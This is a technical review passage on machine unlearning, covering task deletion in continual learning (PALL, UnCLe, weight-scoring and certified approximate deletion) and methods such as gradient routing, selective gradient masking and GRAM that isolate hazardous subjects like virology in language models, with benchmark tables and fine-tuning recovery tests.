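1. Give every weight in the network a random score for the new task. The task uses a fixed share α of the weights in each layer, those whose scores are largest in absolute value. As in Winning SubNetworks, these can be free weights or frozen ones from earlier tasks.
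2. Train the scores and the free weights together.
3. Store the task's mask, freeze its weights and discard the scores. Give every weight that no task uses a new random value, so that nothing from this task remains in the free weights.
4. Store a few training examples along with the network's outputs for them.

To delete a task, PALL gives new random values to all the weights trained on its data. Some of them may also be part of later tasks' masks. PALL retrains only these shared weights, usually for 50 steps, to minimise the following loss over the later tasks' stored examples:

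Loss = classification error on the correct label + β × (current output − stored output)²

With β = 0.5, the network learns to give both the correct labels and its old outputs. PALL then deletes the task's mask and stored examples, which frees the weights that no remaining task uses. PALL counts any weight retrained on task B's examples after the deletion of task A as one of B's weights, and resets it again if B is deleted later.

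Özdenizci and colleagues tested PALL on sequences with three deletions at random points and averaged the results over 20 runs. They set α to one divided by the number of tasks. Each cell in the table gives accuracy on the remaining tasks, followed by accuracy on the deleted ones. They report no measured accuracy on deleted tasks for PALL or separate networks, and describe deletion in both as exact.

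| | CIFAR-10, 5 tasks | CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | Tiny ImageNet, 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 95.19 / – | 73.22 / – | 61.69 / – |
| PALL | 94.34 / – | 72.35 / – | 62.14 / – |
| PackNet | 94.77 / 75.76 | 75.01 / 58.19 | 60.50 / 50.72 |
| Winning SubNetworks | 94.15 / 74.76 | 73.64 / 51.52 | 63.67 / 15.16 |
| DER++ | 92.04 / 53.50 | 66.84 / 46.56 | 46.50 / 34.65 |
| Guessing | 50 | 10 | 10 |

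PALL's accuracy was within a percentage point of that of separate networks on all three datasets. PALL took up at most 107 MB on CIFAR-100, compared with 813 MB for ten separate networks. With 100 tasks on Tiny ImageNet, PALL took up 90 MB and separate networks took up 2,063 MB. These figures don't include the 500 to 1,000 images that PALL stores.

Özdenizci and colleagues deleted tasks from PackNet and Winning SubNetworks by removing only each task's mask, leaving its weights in the network. PackNet still classified 58% of the images from deleted CIFAR-100 tasks correctly. Winning SubNetworks' accuracy on deleted Tiny ImageNet tasks fell to 15%, not far above chance. Judged by accuracy alone, the deletion from Winning SubNetworks would look largely successful, even though all the weights trained on the deleted tasks were still there.

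### How much retraining PALL needs

On CIFAR-100, deleting a task required retraining an average of 422,000 weights, which is 2% of the network and about a fifth as many weights as one task uses. The next table, also for CIFAR-100, shows the effect of the number of retraining steps. The average loss covers all remaining tasks, including those learned before the deleted one, which lose nothing.

| Retraining steps | Accuracy on remaining tasks (%) | Average loss per deletion (points) | Largest loss on one task (points) |
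|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.24 | 1.44 | 5.31 |
| 10 | 71.65 | 0.82 | 3.85 |
| 50 | 72.35 | 0.40 | 2.17 |
| 100 | 72.46 | 0.38 | 2.39 |

Most of the benefit came within 50 steps, which took less than two seconds. Learning a task took 31 seconds per pass over its data, compared with 3 seconds for a separate network, because PALL has to mask the gradient of every weight. The difference was small on a transformer.

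The stored examples also have to be representative. Özdenizci and colleagues tested storing the images that were hardest for the network to classify, measured by closeness to the boundary between classes. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 81.83%, compared with 94.25% when the stored images were chosen at random.

Each repair leaves some damage, which adds up over many deletions. Özdenizci and colleagues tested this on Tiny ImageNet split into 100 tasks, with each task using 2.5% of the weights. PALL's accuracy was 86.11% after three deletions, 84.29% after 20 and 79.77% after 50. Separate networks stayed at about 87%. Using 1% of the weights per task raised PALL's accuracy after 50 deletions to 81.36%.

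They also tested a version in which tasks share no weights. It scored 83.75% after three deletions, 2.4 points below PALL, which reuses weights. They did not test this version with 50 deletions, but it would probably have stayed close to 83.75% and beaten PALL, because deleting one task cannot damage another when the tasks share no weights. Reuse therefore seems worthwhile when deletions are rare, but not when users delete half the tasks.

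### Whether PALL's deletion is exact

PALL claims that its deletion is exact by design, leaving the network as if it had never learned the task. This holds for the most recent task. Once C is deleted, the network has A's and B's weights and random values everywhere else, just as it did before it learned C.

The claim does not hold in general for an earlier task. If the operator deletes A, PALL resets the weights trained on A's data but keeps B's mask and the weights trained on B's data. PALL chose B's mask while A's trained weights were available, and trained B's new weights to work with the ones it reused. A network that had never learned A would have had different weights to choose from. The same applies to C.

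The retraining can restore some of A's influence. In the one-weight model, A's weight is 2, B's own weight is 1, and their sum gives B's correct output of 3 for an input of 1. If PALL resets A's weight to 0.1, the output for B drops to 1.1, and PALL trains the reset weight to bring the output back to 3. B's own weight stays fixed at 1, so the reset weight has to return to 2, and PALL would recover A's rule using only B's data.

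A large network can fit its stored examples in many ways, so this may not happen neatly. Özdenizci and colleagues checked that the retrained weights did not return to their old values, and found average differences between 0.002 and 0.021. But a random reset followed by 50 training steps would almost certainly leave some difference, even if the network still contained information about A. A stronger test would compare the network with others trained without A, as Liu and colleagues did.

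The stored outputs can also carry A's influence. PALL records B's outputs while B is still using A's weights, then trains the reset weights to reproduce those outputs. Setting β to zero would remove this influence, and on CIFAR-100 it lowered accuracy only from 72.35% to 71.98%. However, it would not change B's mask or B's own weights.

PALL therefore guarantees that no remaining weight was trained directly on the deleted task's data. This is useful but weaker than exact unlearning. It is unknown how much an attacker could learn about the deleted task from the remaining weights.

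The alternatives that leave nothing of A are much less accurate or less flexible. Özdenizci and colleagues tried resetting the entire network after each deletion and retraining it on the remaining tasks' stored examples, which gave 34.50% accuracy on CIFAR-100. Another option is to divide the weights among the tasks at random before training and allow no sharing. Each task then trains independently, so deletion is exact. With 100 tasks on Tiny ImageNet, this method scored 80.70%, 5.4 points below PALL after three deletions.

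### Deleted tasks that resurface

A deletion can look complete at first but fail when the network continues learning. In *An Unlearning Framework for Continual Learning*, Adhikari, Kumaravelu and Srijith (2025) studied this with six unlearning methods designed for networks that train only once. They combined each method with DER++ and ran it on a mixed sequence of learning and deletion requests over 20 tasks from Tiny ImageNet.

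Adhikari and colleagues tracked one task's accuracy through the whole sequence. It fell when the operator deleted other tasks, then partly recovered as the network trained on stored examples during later learning. Deleting the task itself also removed its stored examples, yet its accuracy rose again during the final run of new tasks under every method except one that had already ruined the whole network. The researchers attribute this rise to similarities between the new tasks and the deleted one. Since the new tasks did not include the deleted classes, the network must have kept some of what it had learned about them.

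They propose two measures:

Spill of a deletion = the sum, over all other tasks, of |accuracy before − accuracy after|

Relapse of a deleted task = |accuracy just after its deletion − accuracy at the end|

The table gives results on CIFAR-100, averaged over three runs. Bad Teacher trains the network to imitate a random network on the data to be deleted. SalUn changes only the weights that respond most strongly to that data. SCRUB pushes the network away from its old outputs on that data. UnCLe is Adhikari and colleagues' own method.

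| | Accuracy on remaining tasks (%) | Accuracy on deleted tasks (%) | Spill | Relapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad Teacher | 61.75 | 14.57 | 14.61 | 23.57 |
| SalUn | 66.56 | 44.89 | 7.55 | 9.23 |
| SCRUB | 29.45 | 10.06 | 28.02 | 0.51 |
| UnCLe | 62.65 | 10.00 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Separate networks | 63.10 | – | – | – |

The relapse measure counts both rises and falls in accuracy, so a high score does not always mean that accuracy on deleted tasks recovered. Bad Teacher's deleted tasks ended at an average accuracy of 14.57%, so its relapse of 23.57 points must include some further falls after the deletion. SCRUB's low relapse is not a success, because it also destroyed most of the network's ability on the remaining tasks. The tracked accuracy is better evidence that deleted tasks can resurface.

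UnCLe uses a hypernetwork, a network that generates the weights of another network. The hypernetwork turns each task's embedding, a short list of numbers, into the weights for that task. While it learns a new task, a penalty discourages changes to the weights it generates for the old ones. The model hardly grows, because a new task adds only an embedding.

To delete task f, UnCLe trains the hypernetwork H to turn the embedding e(f) into noise:

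Loss = γ × the average of |H(e(f)) − z|² over random samples z + change in the remaining tasks' weights

This requires no data from any task. The loss moves the generated weights towards zero, because their average squared distance to random samples centred on zero is smallest when they are all zero. A network with such weights would perform at chance, but it would not resemble a randomly initialised network, which is how Adhikari and colleagues describe the result.

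UnCLe had by far the lowest spill on all four datasets. Its relapse was low on CIFAR-100 but 8.70 on MNIST with shuffled pixels, where three other methods had lower relapse. Even there, accuracy on the deleted tasks ended at 10.00%, exactly chance, so the model had not recovered them in any useful sense.

Deleting tasks also helped UnCLe learn new ones. On Tiny ImageNet, its average accuracy on the remaining tasks was 55.24%, compared with 50.47% for the same hypernetwork without any deletions. On the two easier datasets, where the hypernetwork was not yet full, deletion made almost no difference.

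However, all the tasks share the hypernetwork, so UnCLe does not isolate what it learned from each one. The deleted task's data shaped the shared weights, and the penalty preserves the weights that the hypernetwork generates for other tasks, including any benefit those tasks gained from the deleted one. An attack that tried to identify the training data did no better than guessing, which suggests that little can be recovered that way but does not show that the deletion was exact.

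### Weights with more than one role

PALL records which weights each task trained. An ordinary network has no such record, so an operator would have to work out afterwards which weights matter for the data to be deleted. Vahedifar, Bozorgtabar and Zhang (2026), in *Learning with Unlearning*, do this by scoring each weight twice, once on a sample of the data to keep and once on the data to delete. The score is the average squared gradient, the same idea that elastic weight consolidation uses to estimate a weight's importance. They then divide the weights into four groups:

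| Important for | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Mainly the data to keep | Freeze |
| Mainly the data to delete | Reset to random values and make available for new tasks |
| Both | Change gradually to worsen performance on the data to delete |
| Neither | Use for new tasks |

The third group is the difficult one. For these weights, the method moves in the direction that increases the error on the data to delete, after removing the part of that step that would affect the data to keep:

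Step = g(delete) − [g(delete) · g(keep) / |g(keep)|²] × g(keep)

Here g is the gradient of the error. If g(delete) is (3, 1) and g(keep) is (1, 0), the step is (0, 1). This step changes only the second weight, which has no immediate effect on the error on the data to keep. The calculation is reliable only for small steps, so the method limits how far these weights can move in total.

When Vahedifar and colleagues examined the networks after the final task, about 90% of the weights belonged to the unused group. On all three datasets, only 0.06% mattered mainly for the data to be deleted. Most of the knowledge to be removed was in weights that also mattered for the data to be kept, so simply dividing the weights into ones to keep and ones to delete would have left almost nothing to delete. The exact percentages depend on the chosen thresholds, but the result suggests that ordinary training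 rarely gives knowledge its own weights, and that engineers who want that separation have to build it in during training.

The problem was worst when the data to delete closely resembled the data to keep. Vahedifar and colleagues tried to delete a subclass, a group of images within a broader class, while keeping the rest of that class. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-18 still classified 74.3% of the deleted images correctly, compared with 24.0% for a network retrained without them. The subclass relied on almost the same weights as its parent class, so the method could safely reset hardly any of them.

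They also show how two tests of deletion can give different results. They deleted individual images from a small network trained on CIFAR-100, then used an attack to try to distinguish the network from a retrained one on each deleted image. A score of 50 would mean the attack did no better than guessing.

| | Accuracy on deleted images (%) | Attack score |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the images | 69.5 | – |
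| SalUn | 74.9 | 89.5 |
| Learning with Unlearning | 95.6 | 55.1 |

SalUn scores better on accuracy but much worse under the attack. Vahedifar and colleagues conclude that accuracy is a poor measure of deletion. But the attack score isn't enough on its own either, because an accuracy 26 points above the retrained network's is a clear sign that the images still influence the network, even if the attack can rarely identify a particular one.

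The method also needs the data to be deleted and a small sample of the data to be kept, and a continual learner may have neither. After each deletion, it repairs the network by training it to reproduce, on that sample, the outputs it gave before the deletion. Vahedifar and colleagues acknowledge that those outputs still reflect the deleted data, a problem PALL's stored outputs share.

### A guarantee for approximate deletion

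If exact deletion is too costly, an operator might accept a proven limit on how much influence remains. Hu, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma*, developed such a guarantee for continual learning. It compares the published network with one retrained without the deleted tasks. For every set O of possible weights, it requires that

P(published weights are in O) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained weights are in O) + δ

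and the same with the two networks swapped. The retrained network gets the same kind of random noise as the published one. When ε and δ are both zero, the two distributions are identical and deletion is exact. Larger values allow a larger difference.

The guarantee works by adding enough noise to hide the difference between the two networks. Hu and colleagues therefore needed an upper limit on how far apart their weights can be. They derived it for a learner that does not use parameter isolation. All tasks share the same weights, and a penalty of strength λ keeps the weights close to their values after the previous task. If one task is deleted after the network has learned g further tasks, the limit is:

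Distance ≤ (L/λ) × [λ/(λ + μ)]^g

L is the steepest slope of the loss, and μ is a lower limit on its curvature. When μ is positive, the deleted task's influence shrinks with every later task. If L and μ are both 1 and the penalty strength λ is 1, the limit on that influence falls from 1 just after learning the task to 0.001 after ten more. With λ = 4, it falls from 0.25 to 0.027. A stronger penalty helps the network remember old tasks, but after ten more tasks the limit on the deleted task's influence is about 27 times higher. Hu and colleagues describe this as a conflict between retaining old tasks and deleting them.

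Old tasks are the easiest to delete in this kind of network because later training has overwritten much of their influence. Isolation preserves that influence by freezing A's features, so every later task that uses them depends on A as much as the first one did.

This gradual forgetting works badly for recent tasks, which need a lot of noise. Hu and colleagues also developed a more precise method. For each task, it stores the change in the weights and an estimate of the loss's curvature. To delete a task, it uses these to calculate how the task affected later training and subtracts the effect. The table gives results for CIFAR-100 split into 30 tasks.

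| | Time (seconds) | Peak memory (MB) | Distance from retrained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | 951 | 932 | 0 |
| Gradual forgetting only | 261 | 974 | 0.084 |
| Stored curvature, detailed | 269 | 5,679 | 0.009 |
| Stored curvature, one value per weight | 284 | 1,130 | 0.009 |
| One value per weight, older values discarded | 278 | 1,114 | 0.045 |

Storing one curvature value per weight used a fifth of the memory of the detailed version and brought the network almost as close to a fully retrained one. This method took less than a third of the time of retraining.

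The order of the requests also affected the error. Deletion is simplest when each request concerns only tasks learned since the previous deletion. If a request goes further back, the method has to account for how the old task affected earlier corrections. With detailed curvature estimates, deleting the same tasks in two different orders led to a twofold difference in error.

The guarantee depends on assumptions about the loss and on the weights staying within a limited region during training. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, Hu and colleagues trained only a three-layer classifier with about 420,000 weights on top of a pretrained network. As with Piggyback, deleting a task from the classifier does not remove related abilities from the pretrained network. The basic version protects only the published weights. The operator keeps a noise-free internal copy for learning later tasks, and that copy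 may still contain information from the deleted data. A stricter version by Hu and colleagues also covers the internal copy.

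## 2024 to 2026: isolating hazardous knowledge while a language model trains

In continual learning, the last task in a sequence is easy to delete because no other task builds on it. Since 2024, researchers have tried to make hazardous knowledge similarly easy to remove from language models. They reserve some parameters for a subject such as virology, steer what the model learns about it into them, and delete those parameters after training. Continual learning separates tasks by training on them in order, but a language model trains on virology papers mixed in with other text, so the researchers have to create the separation themselves.

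Methods are usually compared with data filtering, which removes the hazardous text before training. A model trained on perfectly filtered data has never seen that text. Exact unlearning is defined by matching such a model, so no method can remove more of the text's influence. In practice, filtering depends on accurate labels, and a developer who wants to offer different subjects to different users has to train a new model for each combination of subjects.

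### Two ways to mask a gradient

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed masking gradients according to the training example, so that chosen data update only chosen parameters. PackNet and HAT also mask gradients, but according to what earlier tasks have used. Let g(w, x) be the gradient for weight w on example x, and η the learning rate. The two rules are:

PackNet and HAT: change in w = −η × [1 − P(w)] × g(w, x)

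Gradient routing: change in w = −η × α(w, x) × g(w, x)

P(w) is the degree to which the weight w is reserved for earlier tasks. It is 0 or 1 in PackNet, and the smaller of two accumulated gates in HAT. In the simplest form of gradient routing, α is 0 if x has a hazard label and w is a shared weight. Otherwise it is 1. The table shows the size of one step for a gradient of 0.4 and a learning rate of 0.05.

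| | Old or shared weight | New or dedicated weight |
|---|---|---|
| PackNet or HAT, any example from the new task | 0 | 0.02 |
| Gradient routing, hazardous text | 0 | 0.02 |
| Gradient routing, ordinary text | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The first two rows are identical, but the zeros have different purposes. In PackNet and HAT, the zero protects the knowledge in an old weight from damage by new data. In gradient routing, it keeps hazardous text from changing a weight that will survive the deletion, as containment requires. The last row has no equivalent in PackNet, which no longer trains the old weight.

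Masking the gradients from hazardous text does not guarantee that its influence stays in the dedicated weights. Suppose a model outputs (s + d) × x, where s is a shared weight and d is a dedicated one. Hazardous text has already set d to 2, and the correct output for ordinary text is 3x. If training on ordinary text adjusts s while d is active, s will stop at 1. Deleting d then leaves an output of x instead of 3x, and anyone who knows the correct output can infer from s that d was 2, even though no hazardous example changed s. Setting d to zero whenever the model trains on ordinary text solves both problems, because training then moves s to 3 and the output is still 3x after d is deleted.

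### Whether the newer methods descend from continual learning

The papers' citations suggest that gradient routing resembles continual learning but did not develop from it. In an appendix, Cloud and colleagues describe PackNet as alternating between pruning and gradient routing, and say Piggyback also fits their scheme if its masks count as parameters. The main difference they see is that the user of gradient routing decides which parameters each kind of data updates. They do not cite progressive networks or HAT, although HAT's gradient rule is one of the closest to theirs. Most of the related work they discuss concerns modular networks and unlearning.

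Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a variant called selective gradient masking. They cite no continual-learning work and compare their masking to LoRA. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, introduced gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM). They cite PackNet, Piggyback, HAT and progressive networks only to explain that their setting differs because all the data are available at once. They trace GRAM's design to gradient routing, selective gradient masking and DEMix, an earlier language model with a separate expert for each domain of text.

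The citations show that the three papers form a separate line of research, though the researchers may have been influenced by work they did not mention. Alex Cloud is an author of all three, so their results do not independently confirm one another.

### Gradient routing on stories and virology

In the original method, Cloud and colleagues apply the mask while the error signal travels backwards through the network:

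Signal at unit v = the sum, over all units u that v feeds, of α × signal at u × ∂u/∂v

Blocking the signal at one unit also changes the gradients of the weights before it, so the method is more disruptive than masking each weight's gradient separately.

Their first unlearning experiment used a language model with 28 million parameters, trained on 400,000 simple children's stories. They wanted to remove what it learned from the 20% of stories that mention trees, forests or woodlands. They added 64 neurons to each of the first five layers and set α separately for each token, a word or part of a word. For "tree", α was −0.75 at the original neurons, so training pushed these away from predicting the word while the added neurons learned it. For "bird", which is common in both kinds of story but more so in those that mention trees, α works out at about 0.27. After training, they deleted the added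 neurons and briefly retrained the model on 64 ordinary stories.

With complete labels, filtering was the most resistant to retraining on the deleted stories. After Cloud and colleagues corrected for general damage to the model, gradient routing matched RMU, a method that corrupts a finished model's internal representation of unwanted text. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more than filtering did. But it also made the model worse at ordinary stories, in proportion to how much text the researchers routed. In one sample, a girl named Lily finds a toy "under a big", with the noun missing.

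They then trained a model with 700 million parameters on web text and a set of biology papers compiled for research on unlearning hazardous knowledge. They routed only 20 tokens, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. The table gives the loss, which is higher when the model assigns less probability to the actual next token. The last column gives the loss after 32 steps of retraining on web text and 20 on two biology samples.

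| | Before deletion | After deletion | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology papers | 2.596 | 4.283 | 2.778 |
| Biology papers, without the 20 routed tokens | 2.567 | 4.205 | 2.738 |
| Web text | 2.925 | 4.864 | 2.957 |

The deletion at first hurt the model's performance on web text even more than on biology. Retraining repaired most of the damage, but the loss remained 0.182 higher on biology and 0.032 higher on web text. This means the model gave the correct next token about 17% less probability on biology and 3% less on web text. Cloud and colleagues did not compare this model with one trained on filtered data, so it is unclear how much worse the filtered model would have done on biology.

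### Selective gradient masking on Wikipedia

Shilov and colleagues changed both the backward and the forward pass. They masked the gradients of the shared weights directly, and they switched off the dedicated parameters when the model trained on text known to be harmless.

| Text | Dedicated parameters in the forward pass | Shared weights | Dedicated parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled hazardous | On | No update | Update |
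| Labelled ordinary | Off | Update | No update |
| Unlabelled | On | Update | Update |

The second row shows the solution from the two-weight example, which needs only a modest amount of text reliably labelled "ordinary". In the main experiment, 10% of the non-biology text had this label, and the other 90% was treated as unlabelled.

That experiment trained a 254-million-parameter model on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. In each layer, biology received 64 of the 4,096 neurons and one of the 32 attention heads, which pass information between tokens. A weak filter removed articles on biology, and a strict one also removed those on medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

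Shilov and colleagues expressed the results as a compute penalty. A penalty of 5% means that ordinary training on all the data would reach the same loss with 5% less computation. The goal is a high penalty on biology.

| | Biology (%) | Medicine, chemistry, environment (%) | General knowledge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95 | 7 | −10 |
| Strict filter | 96 | 67 | −15 |
| Selective gradient masking | 99 | 38 | 5 |

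Selective gradient masking removed the most biology knowledge, with a small penalty on general knowledge that the paper gives elsewhere as 6%. The filtered models did better on general knowledge than ordinarily trained models because they used the saved computation to train on more general text.

The method compares less favourably with the weak filter on related subjects, where the penalty rose from 7% to 38%. Shilov and colleagues point out that at any given loss on related subjects, their method had removed more biology than either filter, which matters if a developer can train for longer to make up the difference. With a fixed training budget, the weak filter keeps much more medicine and chemistry and still removes most of the biology. The researchers found a similar trade-off when they repeated the experiment to remove military history and warfare.

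### GRAM from 50 million to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues, most of them at the research company AE Studio, added new modules for the hazardous subjects instead of reserving part of the existing network. Each layer has a large core block and one small module per subject:

Layer output = core(h) + the sum, over subjects i, of m(i) × module i(h)

Here h is the layer's input, and m(i) is 1 if module i is on and 0 if it is off. Text on a subject passes through the core and that subject's module. It always updates the module but updates the shared weights only with a set probability. Ordinary text always updates the shared weights and sometimes also passes through one random module, so that the core learns to work with or without modules.

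They measured the results with a compute ratio:

Compute ratio = steps the baseline needs to reach the model's loss / steps the baseline needs to reach its own final loss

The baseline is an ordinary model trained on all the data, so a ratio of 1 means equal performance. The ratio comes from a single model's learning curve, whereas Shilov and colleagues fitted their penalty across models of four sizes, so the two measures are not directly comparable.

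The first test used a model with 26 million parameters and children's stories in 48 categories, four of which had their own modules. The table shows average results across five versions of the model, one with all modules off and four with a single module on. The last column shows the results after fine-tuning on a small sample of the removed stories.

| | Ordinary stories | Retained category | Removed categories | Removed, after fine-tuning |
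|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering, five models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

MaxEnt is an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about the unwanted text. GRAM's results were close to those of filtering on every measure. Even the filtered models reached 0.78 on categories absent from their training data, because most of what a small model learns from a story about aliens is ordinary English.

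The more realistic test used models with 800 million parameters, trained on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. Another 160 million tokens covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a company's private code. GRAM again roughly matched filtering on ordinary text, retained subjects and removed ones. It used the same training compute as one ordinary model, while filtering needed five times as much to produce five versions. The four modules together add about 197 million parameters, but each one makes the core blocks only 10% larger when it is on.

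GRAM's success is surprising because it isolates knowledge so loosely. In the 800-million-parameter run, the shared weights learned from half of all batches on hazardous subjects, and the run drew such batches three or four times as often as their share of the data would imply. GRAM therefore does not meet the definition of containment, and its removal of knowledge cannot be exact. So little of it remained after removal probably because each subject's module was always active on that subject's batches and learned most of the knowledge first.

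Roland and colleagues then trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, increasing the data in proportion. They reported results for the version that kept only virology. As the models grew, the filtered models fell further behind the baseline on the removed subjects but stayed close to it on ordinary text and virology. GRAM followed the same pattern. This is plausibly because larger models get more of their improvement from specialised knowledge, which they cannot pick up from general text. The evidence is weakest at 2 billion and 5 billion parameters, with only one run at each size. GRAM's virology score was also unexpectedly high at 5 billion, which Roland and colleagues attribute to poorly matched settings.

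### Hazardous text without a label

A language model's training data isn't divided into clearly separate tasks, as it is in continual learning. Shilov and colleagues cite a hazardous-biology classifier that catches 98% of the hazardous text, but only 44% of the text it flags is hazardous. Filtering with it would discard over 8% of the training data.

Filtering treats any hazardous text it misses as ordinary text, so the model learns from it normally. Shilov and colleagues measured how much less a model learns under selective gradient masking. They trained a model with 64 million parameters on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove, and left some of the Spanish unlabelled:

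Leakage = Spanish tokens that would give an ordinary model the same Spanish loss / unlabelled Spanish tokens

With 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, the model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After deletion, its Spanish ability matched that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so leakage, the ratio of the two, was 0.7%. Filtering has a leakage of 100% by definition. Leakage after deletion stayed at or below 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and it fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

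Cloud and colleagues call the mechanism absorption. The dedicated parameters first learn useful features from labelled examples. Those features also help to predict similar unlabelled text, which leaves less error for the shared weights to correct. In another of their experiments, they routed only the token "California" to one dimension of a model, and related tokens such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" became associated with that dimension too. Gradient measurements by Shilov and colleagues support this account, showing that unlabelled Spanish mainly changed the dedicated parameters, even with no masking.

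Absorption requires the dedicated parameters to be active when the model reads unlabelled text. DEMix sends each text to only one expert, so unlabelled hazardous text goes only to the ordinary expert. When Cloud and colleagues tested DEMix with incomplete labels, deleting the hazardous expert did not remove the hazardous knowledge. Running tasks through completely separate parameters is therefore a poor design when labels are missing, although it is the safest design when every label is correct.

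Roland and colleagues found the same advantage in larger models. When only half the training data was labeled, GRAM's compute ratio on removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA.

These tests may be easier than real conditions. The unlabelled Spanish was typical Spanish, whereas a classifier is more likely to miss hazardous text that is unusual or indirect, and such text may activate the dedicated parameters less. The virology experiment is somewhat reassuring, since the loss on biology papers rose almost as much when Cloud and colleagues excluded the 20 routed tokens. Isolation also has no advantage when all the target text is labelled. In that case, filtering removed just as much of the model's Spanish and usually did less harm to its English.

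### Learning everything at once

A developer training a language model normally has all the data from the start, so forgetting is no longer the main problem, and hazardous subjects do not have to share whatever weights earlier tasks left free. When Roland and colleagues increased the number of story categories with their own modules from 4 to 20, performance on ordinary stories and retained categories hardly changed, though removal became slightly weaker.

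Mixing the data makes it harder to stop the core from depending on a module. The first virology experiment did not try to prevent this dependence, and the deletion severely damaged the model's performance on ordinary text. Selective gradient masking and GRAM both train the core to work without the dedicated parameters.

A developer could still train in sequence, as Roland and colleagues do in their LoRA comparison. They first train a model on ordinary data, freeze it, and then train a separate adapter for each hazardous subject. Each hazardous subject is therefore a last task, and the frozen model has learned nothing from the labelled hazardous text. In the 800-million-parameter test with complete labels, this approach performed about as well as GRAM. Its results also stayed close to those of filtering across the full range of model sizes. Simple parameter isolation therefore achieves most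 of what GRAM does when the labels are reliable.

With all four adapters switched on, the model did worse on every subject, including virology, than with the virology adapter alone. GRAM's modules combined without loss, even though they were never all active at once during training. Roland and colleagues do not know why the two methods differ. It may be because GRAM's modules learned alongside a core that was still changing, while each adapter learned on its own to correct a fixed model.

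The conditions also favoured the adapter method, because there was little hazardous text and the model made only one pass over it. Roland and colleagues warn that adapters may lack the capacity for longer training.

### Knowledge that benign science also needs

Most continual-learning benchmarks use clearly different tasks, such as recognizing birds and recognizing cars. Hazardous biology, however, shares most of its prerequisites with medicine, and a model will still learn those prerequisites from ordinary text with gradient masking or filtering.

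In an experiment by Cloud and colleagues with handwritten digits, the overlap was large enough that perfect filtering did not remove the ability to represent the missing digits. They trained a network to compress and reconstruct images of only the digits 5 to 9. A decoder could then reconstruct the digits 0 to 4 from their compressed images as accurately as 5 to 9, with an average error of 0.08 for both groups. Gradient routing raised the error on 0 to 4 to 0.32, but only with a strong penalty on keeping unneeded information.

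The Wikipedia results show the opposite risk, which is removing too much knowledge. Medicine and chemistry articles contain some biology, and selective gradient masking probably sent part of what the model learned from them to the biology parameters. This would help explain both the thorough removal and the 38% penalty on related subjects. Absorption makes up for missing labels, but it can also pull in harmless knowledge.

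None of the three papers tries to separate dangerous knowledge from useful knowledge within a field. GRAM's virology module covers virology papers in general, so a user without access to it loses the knowledge behind vaccines as well. Roland and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to cleanly separate wanted from unwanted abilities when the two overlap substantially.

Security researchers and criminal hackers need many of the same skills. Cloud and colleagues suggest that in such cases it may be easier to isolate a tendency than an ability, so a developer might remove a model's inclination to attack. This would be a weaker safeguard because the skills would remain and, as they note, further training could bring the inclination back.

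### Attempts to recover the knowledge

Continual-learning benchmarks don't include an adversary, but someone with access to a model's weights can try to restore what its developer deleted. Researchers simulate this by fine-tuning the model on text about the removed subject. For the Wikipedia models, Shilov and colleagues measured how much biology text it took to lower the loss on biology to that of a model trained on all the data.

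| | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 |

RMU mostly hid the knowledge, while selective gradient masking was as hard to reverse as strict filtering. The 92 million tokens are about two thirds of the biology text in the original training data, so the attacker had to teach the model biology almost from the beginning.

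The model trained with selective gradient masking was slightly worse overall, which could explain part of this resistance. To check, Shilov and colleagues stopped training the filtered models early, when their general knowledge was no better than the masked model's, and repeated the test. Masking then took about as long to reverse as the weak filter. The masked model's biology loss fell faster at first than that of the weakly filtered model, which suggests that masking removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

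GRAM also resisted fine-tuning about as well as filtering did, both on the stories and in the 800-million-parameter models, but MaxEnt did not. The attack on the larger models used about half a million tokens per subject, which Roland and colleagues describe as the work of a limited adversary. They expect a larger attack would partly succeed even against a filtered model.

Someone could also restore an ability without fine-tuning, by putting the missing information in the prompt, and Shilov and colleagues expect their method to be as vulnerable to this as filtering. All three papers measure removal by loss on text. Shilov and colleagues say their models are too small for meaningful tests of dangerous abilities, so the results do not show that a model could no longer help with a harmful task. Roland and colleagues do not know whether the later training that turns a language model into an assistant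 would preserve the separation.

### One run with modules, or a filter

The main argument for isolation is that one training run can provide a model both with and without a capability. A hospital laboratory could use the virology module while the public version runs without it. With four modules, GRAM allows 16 combinations, which filtering would need 16 training runs to match. LoRA adapters also avoid these repeated runs, but they are less reliable when several are active at once.

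Strict isolation can undermine this benefit. Before deletion, the Wikipedia model that Shilov and colleagues trained should have been good at biology, but its compute penalty on the subject was already 85%. Biology text could update only a small part of the network, which was too little to learn the subject well. They got a better full version by dedicating more neurons to biology and letting biology text update some of the shared weights:

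| | Biology penalty before deletion (%) | Biology penalty after deletion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Strict masking | 85 | 99 |
| Looser masking | 30 | 88 |

GRAM's shared updates involve a similar compromise. A developer who only wants the safe version can mask strictly, but one who wants both versions has to accept weaker removal to get a useful expert model.

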